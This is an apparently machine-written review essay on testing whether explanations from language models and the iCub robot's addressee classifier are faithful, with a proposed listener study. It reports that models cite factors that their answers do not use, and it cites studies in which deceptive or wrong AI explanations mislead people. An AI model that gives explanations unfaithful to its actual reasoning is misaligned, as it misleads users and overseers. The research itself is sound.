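*TimeLitmus* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations that language models give for their own predictions. Each model received a series of numbers and a description of an event, such as traffic speeds and a report of an accident. It had to predict how the traffic would respond and explain why. In the finance tasks, the models predicted how a share price would respond to news.

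The test uses pairs of tasks that differ in only one factor, such as how congested the road already was, and that difference should change the answer. The model does each task separately, with no indication that it belongs to a pair.

For pair i, let C_i be 1 if the model cites the changed factor in at least one of its two explanations, and 0 otherwise. Let B_i be 1 if both of its answers are correct. With N pairs,

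citation rate = Σ C_i / N

support rate = Σ C_i B_i / Σ C_i

Gong and colleagues call the support rate the Claim-Supported Dependence Rate. If a model cites the factor in 95 of 100 pairs and gets both answers right in 19 of those 95, its citation rate is 95% and its support rate is 20%.

In the traffic tasks where the researchers changed the series, eight of the ten models cited the changed factor in over 90% of pairs, and two small Qwen models did so in 59% and 27%. But the support rates of all ten models were between 4.4% and 21.6%. In one finance pair, for example, an analyst downgraded a company's shares in one version and upgraded them in the other. The model MiniMax-M3 described each change correctly in its explanation but predicted a strong fall in the price both times.

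The support rate measures accuracy as well as dependence, though. A model whose answer changes from one wrong category to another has responded to the factor, but B_i is still 0. The traffic tasks have three possible answers, so random guessing would get both answers right in 11% of pairs, and five of the ten models did no better than that. Even people got both right in only 47% of the traffic pairs they tried. The models also predicted traffic at least as well from the series alone as from the series and the event together, which suggests they were using the series, but not very well. The low support rates are good evidence that citing a factor doesn't mean using it correctly, but weaker evidence that the models ignored it.

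A developer can adapt the measure to a robot's cues by checking only whether the answer changed. C_i is 1 if the robot named the end, and B_i is 1 if deleting the end changes its answer. The support rate is then the share of "end" cues for which B_i is 1.

This share needs a baseline from the utterances in which the robot named another region. Suppose the robot names the end in 80 of 200 utterances, and deleting the end changes the answer in 20 of those 80 (25%). If deleting the end also changes 30 of the other 120 answers (25%), the cue contains no information about whether the answer depends on the end. If it changes only 6 of them (5%), the cue is informative but still wrong in three cases out of four. Small differences take a lot of data to detect. Reliably distinguishing 40% from 25% would take about 150 utterances in each group, more than the 122 from iCub's live sessions.

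A closer copy of TimeLitmus would use staged recordings. An actor could speak the same sentence twice with the same movements until the end, then turn to the robot in one recording and to another person in the other. No frames are missing, so the inputs look natural, and the developer knows what both answers should be. But ordinary mistakes would lower the share of pairs in which the robot gets both answers right. If it were right 80% of the time and its errors were independent, that share would be only 64%. Gong and colleagues account for this by comparing the share to the product of the accuracies on the two halves of the pairs. In the traffic pairs with a changed series, the two figures differed by less than 5 percentage points for every model.

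### Agreement with the data and with the model

An explanation can describe the data correctly and still be wrong about the classifier. Automatic checks often test only whether the explanation fits the data. In *TSQueryBench* (2026), Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues asked language models to judge explanations of 500 artificial time series. Each series came with a question and three explanations: a correct one, one with the right pattern but wrong numbers, and an incorrect one. For a series with a spike, the correct explanation gave the spike's position and size.

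The models were better at judging explanations than at writing them. Qwen-3 8B wrote a correct explanation 38% of the time but picked out the correct one of three 84% of the time. When it saw one explanation at a time, it put 72% of them into the right category. But LLaMA-3.1 8B and Claude 3 Haiku categorized only 29% and 35% correctly, about the 33% expected from guessing. These are small or old models, and newer ones would probably do better.

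But even a perfect judge of this kind could not check whether a cue explains the classifier's decision, because it has no access to the classifier. It could watch a video and confirm that the speaker turned towards the robot at the end, but the classifier might have based its answer on the beginning. The judge might also reject a correct cue about something unexpected, such as the lighting.

The two kinds of agreement can differ even in very simple data. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, created eight artificial datasets in which they knew exactly where the distinguishing pattern was. They evaluated importance values separately by how well the values located the pattern and by how much more the classifier's confidence fell when they replaced the points rated most important than when they replaced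 those rated least important.

In seven of the eight datasets, the importance values located the pattern better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern. But in six of the eight, the replacement test gave better scores for the other class. For individual series, the two scores were almost unrelated, with average correlations between −0.18 and 0.29. One possible reason is that a classifier doesn't need the whole pattern. If the level of a series rises for 60 steps, the classifier may react only to the jump at the start, and importance values that mark only the jump would be faithful to the classifier.

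A sentence such as "I think you meant me because you turned towards me at the end" therefore needs both a comparison with the video and a deletion test.

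## Finding out what listeners conclude

A time cue can pass every test against the classifier and still mislead a listener. Someone who hears a true sentence such as "My answer depended on the end" may conclude that the robot ignored the beginning, or that people generally show whom they mean at the end of an utterance. Only experiments with listeners can reveal such mistakes. The study of iCub's explanations asked people how they liked the explanations, so evidence about what people conclude has to come from studies of other kinds of explanation.

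### What viewers thought of the robot's explanations

Bečková and colleagues showed 60 laypeople a video of the robot in three staged conversations, set in a shopping mall, a restaurant and a home. The viewers then rated its spoken explanations, the graphics on the television and its facial expressions on 7-point scales. (The robot's mouth looked happy when its confidence was above 80%, and its eyebrows pointed towards the person it thought the speaker meant.) The table gives the average ratings:

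| | Satisfaction | Usefulness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 5.26 | 5.04 | 2.80 |
| Graphics | 5.03 | 4.74 | 3.28 |
| Face | 4.30 | 4.38 | 2.63 |

Viewers were significantly more satisfied with the speech and the graphics than with the face. They also found the speech more useful than the face, and the graphics more intrusive than the face. Speech and graphics did not differ significantly on any of the three scales, so the study doesn't show that people prefer words to pictures.

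Viewers who found the explanations more useful also trusted the robot more. Each extra point of rated usefulness was associated with 0.42 points more affective trust, which rests on feelings towards the robot, and 0.31 points more cognitive trust, which rests on judgements about it. For spoken explanations, viewers' ratings of the robot's competence, warmth and agency accounted for almost all of the link between usefulness and affective trust. Bečková and colleagues take this to mean that useful explanations help to build trust. But they did not vary usefulness experimentally, and viewers who liked the robot may have rated it highly on everything.

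More trust isn't always better. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes an experiment in which the explanations always supported the AI's answer, even when it was wrong, and people who trusted the AI more performed worse.

The ratings are weak evidence about the time cue itself, because the robot's spoken explanations also mentioned the speaker's non-verbal behaviour, and the robot could correct itself aloud after finding nobody in the direction it had estimated. Viewers may have found the corrections useful and the time cue pointless, and the average rating would be the same.

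All the viewers saw the same video, so there were no comparison groups with false cues or without cues. Nobody had to show what they had understood. A robot that named a random part of each utterance might have received the same usefulness rating of 5.04. This possibility is worth taking seriously because participants in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) found two conflicting explanations more useful than a single one but were not significantly better at detecting misinformation.

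### Highlighting the wrong stretch of time

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an explanation points to the wrong time. They generated randomly fluctuating curves of 200 time points and added a peak or valley, 30 points long, at a random place in each. Curves with a peak belonged to class A, and those with a valley to class B. The researchers used this rule instead of a real classifier, so they knew exactly which stretch each decision depended on, but they told participants that an AI had made the decisions.

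A heat map highlighted that stretch for one group. For three other groups, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right points. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
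| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The two lowest groups did significantly worse than the group with exact highlighting. The result for the 85% group was inconclusive. Yet 40% and 37% of the two lowest groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the group with exact highlighting. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their performance only when the highlighting was exact, and even then only weakly to moderately (0.28 to 0.43).

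Exact highlighting wasn't enough for everyone. Of the 51 people who saw it, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, but many others scored close to chance. The heat map showed where to look but not whether a peak or a valley there indicated class A. A time cue such as "the end" also leaves this out.

A spoken cue that named only the beginning, middle or end of each curve would hide most of the errors that Baer and colleagues introduced. Their largest shift moved the highlighting by 13.5 points, which would have changed the word for about one curve in six. In those cases, listeners would search a different third of the curve. Even with the right word, they would have to find a 30-point bump in a stretch of about 67 points, so a correct cue would probably help less than exact highlighting did.

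Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the results at 70% and 55% were poor because the shifted highlighting misled people or because it just didn't help them.

### Convincing explanations that are wrong

An explanation can do harm even when the answer it comes with is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to tell apart three architectural styles (Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian). Each participant classified 24 buildings, the first six and last six without help. For the middle twelve, one group still had no help, one received an AI's answers, and two received the answers with an explanation of up to three sentences. All of the AI's answers were correct, but in one of the two groups given explanations, the explanation described features of a different style.

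People who had read the incorrect explanations did worse when they later classified buildings alone, and they described the styles less accurately. They also did worse while the AI was still helping them, even though they could have copied its answers.

A person who often talks to iCub could learn a false lesson in the same way. If the robot keeps naming the end of an utterance, a speaker might start looking at it only during their last few words. If the robot's answers depend on the beginning, it would then misunderstand them more often. The effect is likely to be smaller than with the buildings, because Spitzer and colleagues' participants were trying to learn, and the explanations they received named visible details they could use on the next building. A restaurant guest hears two or three short cues and has no reason to study them.

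Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues. Each participant judged 80 images: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both. The AI was right about 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

The most harmful combination was a wrong answer with a mostly correct text. Participants were then 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation. Averaged over all images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, so reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. Participants also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with texts, although the same classifier had produced both sets of answers.

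Whether this applies to iCub depends on who is listening. Speakers know whom they were addressing, so a cue can't persuade them that a wrong estimate is right, but it can mislead them about the reason for the mistake. Someone who doesn't know whom the speaker meant, such as another guest or an employee reading the robot's log later, could be persuaded, though probably less easily than by a detailed clinical text. Kayser and colleagues studied medical correctness rather than faithfulness, so their results don't show what happens when a text is wrong about how the classifier reached its answer.

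*Explanations Considered Harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) paired correct advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations. The explanations influenced people so strongly that they did not check whether the advice was correct, which the researchers call the "XAI halo effect". Listeners in a conversation can't replay the utterance, so an explanation has less checking to discourage. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. This study is less like iCub's case, because a sentence that only names a part of an utterance makes hardly any argument.

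False explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had participants judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI's prediction to help them. Some participants also received plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation, and participants generally preferred their own intuition. People watching a conversation probably also have a firm opinion about whom the speaker is looking at, which should keep them from being misled in clear cases. The cue is more likely to sway them when the speaker's behaviour is ambiguous, which is also when the robot is most likely to be wrong.

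### Explanations that helped

Some explanations improve people's judgement, as the texts about facial movements did in the experiment by Nahulanthran and colleagues. In the X-ray study, a text together with a heat map raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points compared with no explanation, but only when the explanation was about as good as the answer. The quality of the explanation then helped people tell whether the answer was right.

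A time cue can expose an error if the listener remembers the part it names. Suppose the robot turns to another guest and says that the end mattered most. An observer who remembers that the speaker was looking at the menu at the end now has a reason to doubt the estimate. This works only if the cue is faithful and "the end" means roughly the same stretch of time to the observer as it does in the program. The second condition is uncertain because such words are vague.

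People may benefit more from knowing when a system tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told participants how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of cases. Their studies involved 225 people and covered fake reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate.

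The results of iCub's live sessions would support such a description. The robot's final estimate was always correct when it was "robot", but wrong about half the time when it was "right", nearly always because the speaker had been addressing the robot. These figures come from the published error rates, before the robot corrected itself using its memory of where people were. A guest would learn more about when to step in from "When I turn to the right, you may have been talking to me" than from "The end mattered most".

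Any test of a cue should include people who get only the answer, because that may help just as much as adding an explanation. DHInsights, a health-technology news site, reports on a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations from a language model and by 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Hiding the robot's choice

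A good way to measure understanding is to hide the answer and see whether the explanation helps people work it out. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot that talks to groups. Their system decides whether the robot should address one person or everyone, and which of five kinds of contribution it should make, such as a question or an acknowledgement. Decision trees approximate the network's choices, and a language model turns the relevant branches into an explanation. One version explains the choice in stages and the other all at once.

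Twenty people watched video clips of the robot with two others. Four clips stopped just before the robot's turn. Participants then read an explanation of what it was about to do, with the addressee and the kind of contribution masked, and filled in both. For four other clips, they made the same prediction without an explanation. They then saw both versions of the explanation side by side and chose the one that better fitted the robot's behaviour.

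Participants preferred the staged version in 45 of 80 comparisons and the other in 23. But neither version significantly improved their predictions compared with no explanation. Collecting only preferences would have made the staged explanations look successful.

The study had only 40 predictions for each version, which was too few to rule out a modest benefit. Even a difference of 20 percentage points could have gone undetected. Nigro and colleagues also point out that the task was hard because several choices were often plausible at the same moment. The explanations described the decision trees rather than the network, and a tree can give the same answer as the network for different reasons.

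Masking matters just as much for iCub. Listeners who hear "I think you are talking to me, and the end mattered most" can report the robot's answer without understanding the time cue. The test has to remove the first half of the sentence and the robot's reaction, leaving only "the end mattered most".

### Three things to measure

In a prediction test, the listener sees the utterance, hears the cue and says what the robot will answer. A response is correct if it matches the robot's answer, even when the robot is wrong. The robot is right about 80% of the time, so a listener who ignores the cue and just judges whom the speaker is addressing could score about 80%. The test should therefore include as many wrong robot answers as right ones. It can also ask what the robot would have answered if the speaker had stopped earlier, which comes closer to testing the dependence claim.

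**Spotting errors.** Here the listener hears the answer and the cue and decides whether the answer is right. Overall accuracy can hide a harmful cue. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. Without a cue, listeners accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they judge 72 + 12 = 84 correctly. With a cue, they accept 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, so they judge 76 + 8 = 84 correctly. Overall accuracy is the same, but listeners now accept 12 wrong answers instead of 8. A study should therefore report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately.

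This measure suits observers. Speakers already know the right answer, so a more useful test for them is whether they can get the robot to understand them on the next attempt.

**Stating what the cue implies.** People who predict well may still have the wrong explanation in mind. Of the 23 best predictors with exact highlighting in Baer and colleagues' study, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of them may simply have found the rule hard to put into words, so specific questions are a useful addition to an open one. After "The end mattered most", a researcher could ask:

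| Question | What it tests | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Did the end get much more weight than the rest, or only a little more? | Attention | The weights |
| Would the robot have answered differently without the end? | Dependence | A deletion test |
| Had the robot's answer already settled before the end? | Timing | A prefix test |
| Do people usually show at the end whom they mean? | Beliefs about people | Studies of conversation, not the cue |

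The last question is there because listeners can mistake a fact about a classifier for a fact about the world. The first experiment in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) suggested that explanations of an AI's predictions can cause this mistake. Laypeople changed their beliefs about what causes what, although the explanations gave them no good reason to. The second experiment tried adding a note that AI systems capture correlations, not causes. A robot has no time for such a note in conversation, so the wording of the cue has to prevent the mistake.

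### A study with true, shuffled and absent cues

These measures could show whether listeners benefit from the truth of a time cue or only from hearing a sentence. The researchers would first collect recordings for which deleting exactly one region changes the robot's answer. They would then assign listeners at random to three groups:

- The true-cue group hears "My answer depended on the end", or whichever region the deletion test identified.
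- The shuffled-cue group hears the same sentences, randomly reassigned among the recordings.
- The no-cue group hears a sentence of similar length that doesn't mention time, such as "I relied on how the speaker looked and moved".

The researchers should shuffle the cues separately among recordings with the same answer. Otherwise, if the robot names the end more often when it answers "left", listeners in the true-cue group could learn that pattern from feedback and predict well without using the cue to interpret the video. Some shuffled cues will be true by chance, about a third if the three regions are equally common. The researchers should keep these, because if the cues were always false, an attentive listener could rule out the named region.

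Listeners would practise on 20 recordings with feedback, as in Baer and colleagues' experiment, and then predict the robot's hidden answer for 20 more. In a second round, they would hear the answers and look for errors. They would then answer the questions about what the cue implies and rate its usefulness on the same scale as the viewers of the iCub video.

If only the true cues improve people's predictions, the content of the cues helps. If true and shuffled cues help equally, mentioning a time may just make people watch more closely. If the shuffled group does worse than the no-cue group, false cues mislead people. Baer and colleagues could not establish this because every group in their study saw an explanation. If people rate true and shuffled cues as equally useful, the robot's usefulness rating of 5.04 is not evidence that its cues are true.

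The study would need many participants. Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. A spoken cue names only a third of the utterance, so its effect may well be smaller. Detecting a difference of 5 points under the same assumptions would take about 150 people per group, or 450 in all. The researchers should also report how many recordings they discarded because no region, or more than one, changed the answer on its own. If they had to discard most recordings, a robot could seldom give such a cue truthfully, however well listeners understood it.
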